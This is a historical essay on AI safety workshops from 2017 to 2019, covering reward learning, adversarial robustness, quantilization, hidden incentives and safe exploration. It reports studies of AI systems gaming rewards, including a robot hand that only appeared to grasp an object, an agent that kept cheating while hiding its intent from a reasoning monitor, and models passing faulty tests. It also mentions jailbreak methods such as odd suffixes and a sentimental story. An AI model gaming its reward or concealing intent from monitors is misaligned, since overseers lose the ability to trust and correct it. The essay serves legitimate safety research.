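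Paul Christiano's talk, "Learning from Human Feedback", shared its subject with a project he worked on at OpenAI that year. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one. A model learned to predict those choices, and the robot was trained to get high scores from that model. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time. In another task, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

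Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute was concerned with the quality of such feedback. He explained in *Predicting Slow Judgments* that easily collected signals correlate with the judgments people reach after careful thought, so a system that optimizes them does well at first but later diverges from what people want. Clicks are one such signal. The most-clicked of ten articles from one newspaper may well be among the best, but the most-clicked of a million articles from everywhere will probably be the one with the most misleading headline.

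Evans wanted systems trained on slow judgments to be competitive with those trained on easily collected signals, which meant they should run about as fast, need similar amounts of data, and not take twenty times as long to train. He worked with Ought, a nonprofit, whose *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes a web app where people estimated quantities, checked political claims and evaluated machine learning papers. The plan was to collect many quick answers and a few slow ones, then predict the slow ones from both. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) reported 25,174 judgments from more than 800 people, but said that the dataset had serious limitations and that a good test of the idea would need more work.

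Jan Leike of DeepMind gave the last talk, "Learning Reward Functions". The following November, he and several co-authors, including Krueger, set out a research programme on the same subject in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). A model learns from a user's feedback which outcomes the user prefers, and an agent then trains to earn a high score from the model. The programme rests on the assumptions that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and his co-authors thought complete trust impossible and aimed instead for a "minimal viable product", a system that people could confidently call more aligned than current ones.

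### Goodfellow's argument

Goodfellow had been bringing up adversarial examples with people interested in safety for at least a year. According to the Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI Unconference on Machine Learning* (2016), participants at an October 2016 event discussed whether some theorem might imply that a system that resists such examples must do worse on ordinary data.

In Long Beach, Goodfellow (2017) argued in *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI* that researchers probably have to solve adversarial robustness before alignment can guarantee safety. He defined alignment as learning and respecting human preferences. On that definition, an image classifier is a model of how people prefer to sort pictures, so researchers had been working on alignment for decades. The results were discouraging, because a change too small to see could still change a classifier's answer, even though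 sorting pictures was among the best-studied preferences anyone had tried to teach a machine.

Goodfellow compared an agent that maximizes a learned reward to somebody attacking an image classifier, as Amodei and colleagues had in 2016. The agent can exploit the reward model's errors without hostile intent, because the options the model overestimates most are by definition the ones with attractive scores.

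The same error in a model does far more damage when an agent searches through more options. If an agent has 10,000 options, a model might correctly rate 9,999 of them between 0 and 10 but give the last a rating of 100 when its true value is −1,000. The model is then 99.99 percent accurate on randomly chosen options. An agent that chooses at random picks the bad option once in 10,000 tries, and loses an average of 0.1 points per try as a result. An agent that takes the highest-rated of 100 random options picks it in 1 percent of tries, and one that looks at 1,000 picks it in 10 percent. An agent that considers all 10,000 picks it every time.

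Making a model more accurate is not enough to prevent disasters if the agent also searches far more options. If each option independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a disaster that the model gives a top rating, an agent with 10,000 options finds at least one 63 percent of the time. Making the model ten times more accurate cuts that to about 10 percent, but an agent that considers a million options will still almost certainly find one.

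Goodfellow (2018) later pointed out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that most machine learning work assumes independent examples from a single distribution. A maximizing agent violates both assumptions. It moves to places where the model saw few training examples, and once it finds a mistake in the model, it can exploit it repeatedly.

#### Imitation and uncertainty

Goodfellow considered whether an agent could avoid the problem by imitating things people have liked before, without maximizing anything. The natural tool was a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. He thought the pictures were better than adversarial examples but "still not a satisfying safety mechanism". One such network put floating symbols in its pictures of cats, presumably because so many cat pictures online have captions.

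Another approach is to build machines that know when they are unsure, and several of the organizers were working on it. At that week's main conference, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues presented *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), in which an agent treats the reward its designer wrote down as evidence about the reward the designer wanted. A designer who pictured only clear roads may reward speed. When the agent meets snow, it should recognize that the stated reward is little evidence about snowy roads. If it can't tell whether driving fast on snow is worth 5 or −20, and driving slowly is worth 1 in either case, a cautious agent slows down.

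Goodfellow objected that many alignment proposals need accurate estimates of confidence, while models often assign higher confidence to adversarial examples than to ordinary inputs they get right. In the off-switch game, if the person errs 10 percent of the time, a robot that is 60 percent sure its action is good will wait for the person's decision, but one that is 99 percent sure will act without waiting. An adversarial input that raises the robot's confidence from 60 to 99 percent therefore removes the person's chance to stop a bad action.

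An ordinary classifier might label an input with near certainty even when it is unlike anything in the training data. William Wang's contributed talk, "Safer Classification by Synthesis", proposed a partial remedy. His method trains a separate generator for each class and assigns an input to the class whose generator can best imitate it. If no generator can imitate it closely, the input is probably unlike anything in the training data.

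#### Goodfellow's caveats

The "if" in the claim was deliberate, and Goodfellow devoted a slide to it. He didn't want to imply that alignment was the only or best route to safety. People have different values, and some have bad ones. He thought a model of human preferences, being a black box, was less likely to succeed than a simple principle such as limiting a machine's impact or keeping its actions reversible. People also cooperate without agreeing on everything.

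These caveats weaken Goodfellow's argument less than they appear to. A rule against irreversible actions still needs a system that can recognize them. If that system is a neural network, a maximizing agent can find its mistakes too. Goodfellow wrote in his summary that high-level strategies fail if their low-level building blocks aren't robust, which applies to his alternatives as well as to alignment.

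He also thought that researchers were studying the wrong version of adversarial examples. He opened his slide on future work by stating that examples within the ε bound "are not the real problem". An agent maximizing its score can rearrange the whole room, which changes its input by more than ε. For alignment, he proposed defining robustness over the inputs that reward-maximizers will visit. This is a better target but harder to test, because nobody can list those inputs before building the agent, and a more capable agent will reach more of them. On his last slide, he nevertheless directed the audience to CleverHans, a software library for adversarial examples, most of whose attacks at the time stayed within such bounds.

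Goodfellow suspected that sufficiently accurate models might be impossible, and cited *Adversarial Spheres*, a 2017 paper by Justin Gilmer and colleagues. The geometry is simple. Treat inputs as points on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and suppose the model gets a fraction μ of the surface wrong. However those errors are arranged, at least half of all points lie within about

z/√n

of an error, where z is the number of standard deviations that cuts off a tail of size μ on a bell curve. With 500 dimensions and one error in 1,000, z is 3.09 and the distance is 0.14. With one error in a million, z is 4.75 and the distance is 0.21. A model a thousand times more accurate is only about one and a half times as far from its nearest mistake.

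A commenter in the forum discussion *Deep learning is not unusually susceptible to adversarial examples* similarly concluded that, in high dimensions, if a model consisting mostly of linear units makes any errors at all, small changes to its input will be enough to cause one. The calculation leaves room for robust models because real photographs don't spread evenly over a sphere, but it explains why accuracy alone shouldn't be expected to make a model robust.

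### What happened to the defences

Goodfellow described two recent defences as progress and said there was "a long road ahead". One was thermometer encoding, which Goodfellow had also presented at the security workshop the day before. It represents brightness as a series of separate digits. On a ten-step scale, a brightness of 0.37 becomes three ones and seven zeros, like the column in a thermometer. Attackers usually follow the slope of the network's error to find a harmful change, and a code that moves in jumps has no useful slope.

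The defence failed within two months. In February 2018 Anish Athalye, whose team had made the turtle that classifiers mistook for a rifle, got around it with Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. They replaced the encoding's jumps with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, and left the rest of the network unchanged. With pixel changes of about 3 percent, the accuracy of thermometer encoding by itself fell to zero on CIFAR-10. Combined with adversarial training, it did no better than adversarial training alone.

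The other defence, ensemble adversarial training, trained a model to resist attacks made on several other models. It was designed to stop attackers who can't see inside the model and must develop their attacks on a substitute. Goodfellow reported that all ten leading entries in one round of a competition used it. Its developers, including Florian Tramèr and Nicolas Papernot, later acknowledged that more elaborate attacks of this kind reduced its accuracy. It remained useful against simple attacks, but a maximizing agent constantly interacts with its reward model and doesn't need a substitute.

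Carlini later applied this history to language models in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. The models look aligned in ordinary use, he said, but people want them to be aligned in the worst case. A string of odd characters at the end of a request can defeat the training, and so can a sentimental story about a mother who read recipes for napalm at bedtime. The parallel with the classifiers of 2017 is close, though the attacker here is a person. It supports Goodfellow's premise that learned preferences are brittle, but it is weaker evidence on whether a machine in training would find the same weak points.

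### What happens when an agent optimizes a learned judge

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this second effect in 2022. Asking people to judge millions of answers would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model instead. They trained smaller models to imitate its judgments, optimized a language model's answers against the imitations, and scored the results with the large model. These scores rose at first and then fell.

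When the system writes n answers and returns the one the imitation likes best, the change in the true score follows

d(α − βd),

where d measures how far this selection has moved the system from its original behaviour (it is the square root of a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The constants α and β depend on the imitation. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to taking the best of about 150 answers. The whole gain disappears at d = 4, or the best of about 24 million. Larger imitations held up better.

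The mechanism Goodfellow described is therefore real, but its effect was milder in this experiment than in the example with 10,000 options. The learned judge was useful for a long way before it became harmful, and a developer with access to the true score could have stopped at the peak. Outside the laboratory, nobody has the true score, and developers can only collect more human opinions.

A 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, also at OpenAI, came closer to what Goodfellow feared. It concerned reward gaming, which a panel at the 2019 Safe Machine Learning workshop also discussed. An agent in training was cheating on programming tasks, and a second language model caught much of the cheating by reading the agent's written reasoning. The researchers then made the second model's output part of the reward. Moderate training with this reward helped, but with more of it the agent kept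 cheating and stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning, so the second model no longer worked well as a monitor.

#### Does the judge have to be robust in advance?

The example with 10,000 options assumes that the model never changes. In Christiano's experiments, people kept comparing new clips while the robot trained, so they could see each trick and mark it down. If the agent picks the disaster, a person rates it −1,000, and the agent doesn't pick it again. With 30 such errors among the options, the agent needs at most 30 corrections, and fewer if the model generalizes from them. On this view, a judge that isn't robust requires extra labels, and larger models tend to need fewer labels to learn each lesson.

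This is a good reply for backflips, but it depends on surviving each mistake. The intrinsic-fear method from Barcelona had the same weakness, since it also needed a catastrophe to learn from. The person also has to recognize the mistake, and the people who watched the robot hand hover in front of the camera did not. Goodfellow was talking about guarantees, and a procedure that corrects errors after they occur can't provide them. Leike had the more modest aim of building a system better than the current ones. That aim allows for some errors, so he could accept Goodfellow's claim and continue with reward modelling.

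FAR AI, the nonprofit behind a later series of alignment workshops, described the worry more fully in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many alignment plans use a helper model, such as a reward model or a monitor, to train or check the main system. FAR AI's researchers rated a range of these plans by whether the main system could exploit its helper and would have an incentive to. They rated many as high-risk and none as risk-free, although they called the ratings subjective.

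FAR AI's researchers were less worried about a main system that is aligned but that outsiders can fool, especially if it can improve itself and fix the fault. This distinction usefully narrows Goodfellow's claim. For alignment, the part that defines or enforces the objective has to be robust first, and a self-driving car's ability to recognize a defaced stop sign can wait. The researchers also allowed that even superintelligent systems might never become robust, a prospect close to the one Goodfellow had raised with *Adversarial Spheres*.

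### Krakovna's verdict

In her conference report, "AI safety going mainstream at NIPS 2017", Victoria Krakovna thought that near-term safety had already entered the mainstream and that long-term safety was slowly getting there. *MIRI's January 2018 Newsletter* (2018), which appears on the Future of Life Institute's website, highlighted this central judgment. For long-term safety, Krakovna pointed to several talks at the main conference and to the Aligned AI workshop.

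That was a clear change from 2016, when Krakovna had found six papers to highlight. In 2017 long-term safety had its own workshop, and *Inverse Reward Design* earned one of the conference's few oral presentations. Christiano and Singh, who both spoke at the workshop, also had papers at the main conference. But these were mostly the same people and institutions. The Future of Humanity Institute (2018) reported a well-attended lunch on AI safety during the conference, held with help from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports work on existential risk. Good attendance is evidence of interest, though the hosts were keen to report it and gave no figure.

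David Abel, then a doctoral student at Brown University, formed much the same impression. Abel (2017) wrote in *NeurIPS 2017* that safety research was starting to mix with the broader machine learning community, which had long cared about some of the same problems for different reasons and in different language. Abel was not quite an outsider, since he had written a paper with Evans. More than 8,000 people attended the conference, and his five highlights included talks on fusion energy, bias and reproducibility, and a workshop on hierarchical reinforcement learning, but nothing on alignment.

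## Safe Machine Learning, 2019

The Safe Machine Learning workshop took place on Monday 6 May 2019 at ICLR in New Orleans. Victoria Krakovna, who had reported on safety research at NIPS in 2016 and 2017, helped to run it. This was the first year ICLR hosted workshops on particular topics, having previously offered a single track for workshop papers. Krakovna put attendance at around 100. On ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* page, the organizers said they hoped to find overlaps between near-term and long-term safety, and wanted people at the conference to realize that "positive impact does not come for free".

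Four of the eight organizers worked at DeepMind: Krakovna, Silvia Chiappa, Ray Jiang and Jonathan Uesato. The others were Adrià Garriga-Alonso of Cambridge, Andrew Trask of Oxford, Christina Heinze-Deml of ETH Zürich and Adrian Weller, the only one who had also organized Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. Uesato's method for finding an agent's rare failures had appeared the previous December.

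More than 40 people from both communities reviewed the papers. They included Eric Wong and Sven Gowal, who worked on certified defences, as well as Paul Christiano and Jan Leike. After the first call, the organizers extended the deadline to 1 March, raised the page limit from four to eight, and hid the authors' names from reviewers.

### Specification, robustness and assurance

The organizers sorted safety research by the part of the job that goes wrong.

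| Area | What it covers | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | defining the system's purpose | reward hacking, side effects, preference learning, fairness |
| Robustness | designing the system to withstand disturbance | adaptation, verification, worst-case robustness, safe exploration |
| Assurance | monitoring, understanding and controlling the system before and during use | interpretability, monitoring, privacy, interruptibility |

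Interruptibility concerns whether people can stop a system that would earn less reward if stopped.

Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind set out the division into specification, robustness and assurance in September 2018, in the first post on the company's safety research blog, which Krakovna announced under her forum name (Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). Some of their colleagues had already used the first two headings. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built small game boards with a score that the agent never sees. A failure is a specification problem if this score differs from the reward the agent sees, and a robustness problem if the two match. Amodei and colleagues had made much the same distinction in 2016, between wrong objectives and right ones that the system learns badly. Ortega and Maini added assurance, which a designer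 needs because specification and robustness can fail without anybody noticing.

The division was useful for a workshop with this aim because none of the three headings refers to a date or a level of capability. Fairness and reward hacking fit together under specification, since both problems can arise when the measure is a poor stand-in for what people want. A program trained to pick the applicants an employer's managers would have picked scores well by favouring men if the managers did, just as the boat scored points by circling a lagoon. Some of the robustness and assurance questions, including those on low overlap between training and test data and on tools for diagnosing faults, came almost unchanged from Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild.

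The areas overlap more than the table shows. When a system learns its objective from people, an error in that objective is a specification failure, but it happens because the model of people's wishes isn't robust. Goodfellow based his 2017 argument about alignment on this overlap.

Chiappa and Leike presented the same division a month later in a tutorial at ICML, a larger conference, in Long Beach, the same week as a workshop there on uncertainty and robustness. According to ICML's *Safe Machine Learning* abstract, they introduced all three areas but concentrated on specification, particularly fairness and the alignment of reinforcement learning agents. They hoped to get researchers from different areas of safety talking. One listener, in the blog post *[ICML 2019] Day 1* (2019), reported "not many takeaways" beyond the trickiness of reinforcement learning, and thought that agents exploiting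 a bad reward are easy to spot in games but much harder to spot in more abstract applications. The second remark is a fair criticism of the field's favourite examples.

The workshop's headings remained in use after it ended. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later published separate introductory briefs on robustness, interpretability and specification, and another on uncertainty.

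### The talks

Each area had a 30-minute invited talk and a 20-minute contributed talk. Two panels took up another 100 minutes in total, which is a lot for a day with six talks and fits the organizers' aim of getting people to exchange ideas.

Cynthia Rudin, who builds models that people can read, spoke on assurance. She argued that interpretability doesn't have to reduce accuracy, especially in applications, and that it helps with research problems in every area of safety. The first claim is easiest to believe when each input has a clear meaning. A hospital that predicts risk from age, blood pressure and a few test results may do as well with a short points-based score as with a deep network. It is harder to see an equivalent for a photograph stored as 150,528 numbers.

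Dylan Hadfield-Menell spoke on specification, describing how to state the value alignment problem formally using inverse reinforcement learning. He had been presenting versions of this idea since 2016.

In the contributed talk on assurance, Beomsu Kim connected adversarial robustness and interpretability, which had mostly had separate workshops. One way to explain an image classifier's answer is to make a picture showing how much a small change to each pixel would alter the model's loss. This picture often looks like noise for ordinary networks but is easier to interpret for networks that have gone through adversarial training, and Kim presented an explanation of why. If the difference holds generally, adversarial training, a defence against attackers, also helps people see which parts of an image affect a network's answer.

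#### Searching for the worst maze

Avraham Ruderman gave the contributed talk on robustness. He and his co-authors studied agents that find their way through simulated mazes and do well on average. They searched for layouts on which the agents did badly, instead of testing them on more random mazes. They found very simple mazes in which a capable agent never reached the goal.

Uesato's method also addressed the gap between average and worst-case performance, but it used an agent's earlier failures to learn where to search. Ruderman's method searches maze layouts directly, so it can find weaknesses that never appeared in the training records. However, finding a maze where the agent fails proves only that one exists. Predicting how often the agent will fail in use also requires knowing roughly how often such mazes occur.

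#### Goodfellow's sitting duck

Ian Goodfellow argued for defences that keep changing, and had published his reasoning two months earlier in *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019). Research on adversarial examples had stopped assuming that all examples come from one distribution, because the attacker alters each picture. It still treated the examples as independent, although a real attacker can look for one mistake and then repeat it.

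Suppose a classifier gets 2 percent of ordinary pictures wrong, and an attacker may submit 10,000 pictures. The attacker submits ordinary pictures until the classifier errs, which takes 50 tries on average, then submits the misclassified picture again for the remaining 9,950. The classifier is wrong on 99.51 percent of the submissions. Its ordinary error rate would have to be roughly one in 10,000 to keep that figure to 5 percent, and for many tasks even the best possible classifier makes more mistakes than that.

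Goodfellow called any fixed model a "sitting duck". Adversarial training doesn't stop an attacker from finding ordinary pictures that the model misclassifies, and it often makes such errors more common. Certificates don't help either. Wong and Kolter's certified network misread 1.80 percent of unaltered digits, so an attacker would need about 56 tries to find one. Choosing answers at random from fixed probabilities helps a little, but an attacker who finds a single input for which the right answer isn't the most likely can keep the error rate at half or more by submitting it repeatedly.

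Goodfellow's example of a moving target was deliberately crude. The classifier remembers every input and declines to answer if it sees the same one again, so an attacker gains nothing by reusing an input that fooled it. This defence has obvious flaws. It would refuse a legitimate e-mail that went to two people, and an attacker could change a pixel each time. An attacker with his own copy of the model could also collect 10,000 different inputs that fool it in advance and use each one once. Goodfellow meant only to show that a changing model can do better against this attack than any fixed one.

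How much the attack matters depends on the threat model. Someone trying to fool a face recognition system at a guarded door risks arrest with every attempt, so he can't try 50 times unless he can buy the same system and practise at home. Someone trying to get a fake photograph past a detector can upload candidates from anonymous accounts all day. He needs only one to pass, and people will then believe that fake more readily than if there were no detector.

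Goodfellow also suggested that a changing model could request correct labels when it detects something suspicious, much as the robot in Christiano's experiments received new judgments throughout its training. In the talk, he repeated his 2017 advice to look beyond small changes within a fixed bound.

### Thirty-five papers

Krakovna published a count of the accepted papers by topic.

| Topic | Papers |
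|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 14 |
| Interpretability | 5 |
| Long-term safety and value alignment | 5 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 3 |
| Other robustness | 3 |
| Fairness | 2 |
| Verification | 2 |
| Privacy | 1 |

The three areas had equal time on stage but very unequal numbers of posters. Of the 35 papers, 22 were on adversarial examples, verification, other robustness topics or safe reinforcement learning. Two were on fairness, the only near-term specification topic in the table.

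Krakovna attributed the skew to the submissions. Half of the near-term submissions were about adversarial examples, as were 14 of the 30 accepted near-term papers, so reviewing barely changed the proportion. She didn't say why the submissions were so lopsided, but one reason was probably that ideas about adversarial examples were easier to test. In 2019, researchers could test them with standard images, a standard limit on perturbations and free attack software, then compare their results with published ones, while those studying misspecified rewards usually had to create a test first. One long-term paper introduced three new tasks, and its author and a student volunteer spent about four hours playing one of them by hand to produce examples. More people were also working on adversarial examples, and the organizers had invited work on a dozen topics without setting quotas.

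Five papers, or one in seven, were on long-term safety, compared with at least three of 29 in Barcelona. The count of five depends on how papers are classified, since one on reinforcement learning agents that walk into lava could as easily have been listed under safe reinforcement learning.

### The papers on long-term safety

#### Choosing from the top instead of taking the best

Ryan Carey of Oxford tested *quantilization*, which Jessica Taylor of MIRI, an organizer of the 2016 New York workshop, had proposed as a milder alternative to maximizing. A maximizer takes the action with the highest score. A quantilizer ranks the actions people actually take by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, so with q at 0.1 it picks from the best-scoring tenth. With q at 1 it imitates people, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximizer restricted to things people do.

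The method is safer than maximizing because it can make any action at most 1/q times as common as it is among people. In the example from the discussion of Goodfellow's 2017 talk, an agent has 10,000 options, and its model gives 100 points to the one option worth −1,000. If the other ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 10, a maximizer always picks the disastrous option, while someone choosing at random averages about 4.9. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 chooses among the top 1,000 options, picks the disastrous one once in 1,000 tries, and averages about 8.5. With q at 0.01, it picks the disastrous option once in 100 tries and averages slightly less than zero. The best setting lies between maximizing and choosing at random, and finding it requires a rough estimate of how bad the hidden errors are.

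Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, stated the guarantee by splitting the true value of an action into the score U that the designer wrote down and a hidden part that the designer left out. Suppose the hidden part can only subtract, and costs people k on average when they act as they usually do. Then a quantilizer's true value is on average at least

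(its average U) − k/q.

In the example, k is 0.11, the average U for q = 0.1 is 9.59, and the bound is 9.59 − 1.1 = 8.49, which is exactly what the quantilizer gets.

It is important that the hidden part can only subtract. If it can also add without limit, people's usual behaviour may include terrible actions that wonderful ones make up for. A quantilizer might keep the terrible actions, because they score well, and drop the wonderful ones. Carey proved that only plain imitation has any guarantee in this case.

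Carey then tested quantilizers on three games with flawed scores. In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley quickly, but the score rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to stay up and move forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, Carey used the game's own score, which a player can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. He counted this as cheating. He used 901, 3,835 and 380 recorded human games, respectively, and trained each quantilizer to copy the top-scoring fraction.

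The reinforcement learning agents that maximized the score cheated in all three games. One car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, and the hopper leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than these agents every time, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, with q at 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. Krakovna's summary, which says quantilization beat both rivals in all three games, is therefore too favourable, though Carey's abstract suggests the same. Video Pinball was the only game that met the condition for the guarantee, and the method did not do best there. Carey pointed out that the theory doesn't account for a real quantilizer having only a sample of human behaviour and copying it imperfectly.

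Language models now game their training signals too, for example by writing code that passes a faulty test. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming without Modifying the Specification* (ICLR 2026) shares quantilization's premise that the designer may never get the reward right. Its method collects a model's answers to prompts that discourage cheating, then trains the model as if it had given those answers to prompts that allow cheating.

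#### Learners that change their own task

David Krueger, one of the organizers of the 2017 alignment workshop, gave the contributed talk on specification. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, dealt with systems that cause the shift in their own data. Krakovna gave the example of a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee, and could make the prediction easier by waking the owner early every morning. A news site that predicts clicks could improve its accuracy by understanding its readers, or by driving away the ones who are hard to predict.

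Designers often rely on a system being *myopic*, meaning that it learns only from the immediate result of each action and so gains nothing from changing tomorrow's readers. Krueger and colleagues found that population-based training, a common technique, can undo this protection. Several copies of a learner train in parallel, and an outer procedure periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes small random changes to the new copies' settings. This is an example of *meta-learning*, in which one learning process adjusts another.

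*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), a later version of the workshop paper, gives the fullest account. Its main test is a game that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A myopic agent should always defect, and ordinary training produced agents that nearly always did. With population-based training, especially with many learners and frequent replacement, agents often learned to cooperate. Under the payoffs in the table, a learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round and one that always defects earns −1/2, so population-based training copies the cooperator, even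 though each learner trains only on its immediate reward.

Cooperation is unwanted here because it means sacrificing something now to make one's surroundings more profitable later, as the coffee robot does. Krueger and colleagues also found the effect without meta-learning. In three of five runs, a standard myopic method called Q-learning kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it mostly received 0 for cooperating and −1/2 for defecting, and the two moves came to look about equally good.

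The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the game after every round. The cooperator then enters a game that a defector has just left and earns −1, while the defector enters the game the cooperator left and earns 1/2. Selection therefore favours defecting. In the tests, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, but with ten learners and replacement after every round, agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

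The 2020 version also has a simulated news site, in which showing an article makes a reader more interested in its topic and makes readers who dislike it less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Context swapping did not work well in this simulation. Krueger and colleagues acknowledged that they had built the shift into the simulation, so it can't show how strong the effect is on a real site. It does support their main point, that changing the training method can change behaviour even when the objective stays the same, which would make the training method part of the specification.

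#### Lava in unfamiliar places

Zachary Kenton and three colleagues, including Owain Evans, studied whether an agent that has encountered a danger in training will avoid it in a new environment. They used 5×5 grids with one goal worth 1 point and one lava square worth −1. In the harder version, the agent saw only the squares around it. The agent had 50 steps, and the researchers treated running out of time as an acceptable failure but touching lava as a catastrophe.

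In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained a deep Q-network until it had mastered its training boards. It still walked into lava on new boards, even after learning from 1,000 training boards. Other researchers had achieved perfect results in a similar setting with 10,000 boards, but Kenton and colleagues studied the case where a designer can't supply that many.

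They tried two main remedies. The first averaged the estimates of nine networks trained from different random starting points. On one board, a single network would have stepped left into the lava, while the average of the nine did not. The second used a separate classifier trained to recognise moves that lead straight to lava. If the classifier rated the agent's preferred move too dangerous, the agent tried its next choice, and if the classifier rejected every move, the episode ended. Both remedies reduced catastrophes. The classifier was sometimes too cautious, and with more than 100 training boards, the agent using it solved fewer new boards than the unmodified network did. Unlike the intrinsic fear method from Barcelona, the classifier does not change how the agent learns and only blocks moves afterwards.

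The July 2019 version adds a harder test, a simplified form of the game CoinRun in which the agent runs and jumps over lava to reach a coin. Combining five agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes there. Kenton and colleagues suspected this was because the fatal jump comes several steps before the landing, and nothing the agent does in mid-air can save it.

After training on only ten levels, disagreement among the five agents helped to predict a fall one step ahead, and a system might use this to decide when to call a person. It helped less at ten steps ahead or with more training levels. One step before the landing the agent is already in the air, so a warning then is of little use. A person could do more with a warning about a danger that develops slowly.

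#### The other two

In her paper on delegative reinforcement learning, Vanessa Kosoy described an agent that hands some decisions to an adviser so that it can learn without making mistakes it could never recover from. In the only one of the five papers that wasn't about an algorithm, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed regulatory markets, in which governments would require AI developers to buy oversight from private regulators under government supervision.

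### Two panels

Chiappa moderated the first panel, on overlaps between research areas. According to ICLR's *Exploring overlaps and interactions between AI safety research areas* (2019), the panelists were Rudin, Hadfield-Menell, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Catherine Olsson, who worked on security at Google Brain. Krakovna summarized the discussion without saying who made which point. The main conclusion was that progress on interpretability would help with every safety problem, as Rudin had argued that morning. The panel also discussed the comparison between reward gaming and adversarial examples that Amodei and Goodfellow had made in earlier years.

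Krakovna also warned that although near-term and long-term problems are often similar, their solutions might not transfer, because a method that works for a near-term problem may be too narrow to help with value alignment. The long-term papers reported similar failures on a smaller scale. Context swapping worked in a two-move game but not on a simulated news site, and combining several networks kept agents out of lava on a board of 25 squares but made little difference in CoinRun. In both cases the problem stayed much the same, but the solution depended on a detail of the simpler setting. If methods can fail to transfer between two toy problems, the similarity between near-term and long-term problems is weak evidence that a defence for today's image classifiers will restrain a much more capable agent.

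Krakovna moderated the second panel, which was about research priorities. ICLR's *Research priorities in AI safety* (2019) lists Goodfellow, Jiang and Rohin Shah, a Berkeley doctoral student, as panelists. They recommended work on adversarial examples with realistic threat models, better cybersecurity, and definitions of fairness that draw more on social scientists. For value alignment, they wanted more complex test environments, such as the building game Minecraft, where an agent might have to build something new without touching what other players had built.

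## Two workshops of 2019 on uncertainty, robustness and safe decisions

ICML hosted Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning in Long Beach on 14 June 2019, less than six weeks after the New Orleans workshop. It dealt with networks that are confident in wrong predictions. Safety and Robustness in Decision Making, at NeurIPS in Vancouver on 13 December, dealt with choosing actions whose effects are uncertain. Neither workshop's organizers mentioned long-term safety in their aims.

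### Long Beach, June 2019

The Long Beach organizers were Yixuan (Sharon) Li, who was about to join the University of Wisconsin; Balaji Lakshminarayanan of DeepMind; Dan Hendrycks of Berkeley; Justin Gilmer of Google Brain; and Thomas Dietterich, who had helped run the first Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild workshop in 2016. According to the workshop's website (ICML, 2019), they invited papers on calibration, unfamiliar inputs, corrupted or hostile inputs, and applications such as self-driving cars and medical imaging, and Google and DeepMind provided travel awards.

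The workshop book (ICML, 2019) lists five keynotes, six contributed talks of about ten minutes, two poster sessions and a panel that Dietterich moderated. The day opened with 45 presenters announcing their work in 50 minutes. The book gives only these presenters' surnames, so the six contributed talks are the best guide to the accepted papers.

Some of the workshop's contributors also took part in competing workshops. Dawn Song of Berkeley gave a keynote on adversarial machine learning, and on the same day she, Steinhardt, Liang and others ran the workshop on security and privacy in another room. Hendrycks, Steinhardt and Song also had a poster on "natural adversarial examples" at a workshop on generalization, where David Madras showed a paper that he also presented at Dietterich's workshop.

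### When 90 percent means 70

A well-calibrated classifier is right as often as its confidence suggests. If only 70 of 100 predictions made at 90 percent confidence are right, there is a gap of 20 points. To get one figure for a whole model, researchers sort its predictions into bins by confidence and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

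where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose the same classifier makes another 300 predictions at 60 percent confidence and gets 174 of them right, which is 58 percent. The gap in that bin is 2 points, and the average is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 2 = 6.5 points.

In his keynote, Kilian Weinberger of Cornell said that deep networks are typically badly calibrated and that this is easy to fix. One fix, which he had helped to popularize two years earlier, is temperature scaling. It divides the network's scores by a single number T, chosen using examples held back from training, before turning them into probabilities. With two possible answers, a confidence of 90 percent corresponds to log-odds of 2.20 and 70 percent to 0.85, so a T of 2.6 corrects predictions made with 90 percent confidence that are right 70 percent of the time. The division never changes which answer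 scores highest, so accuracy stays the same.

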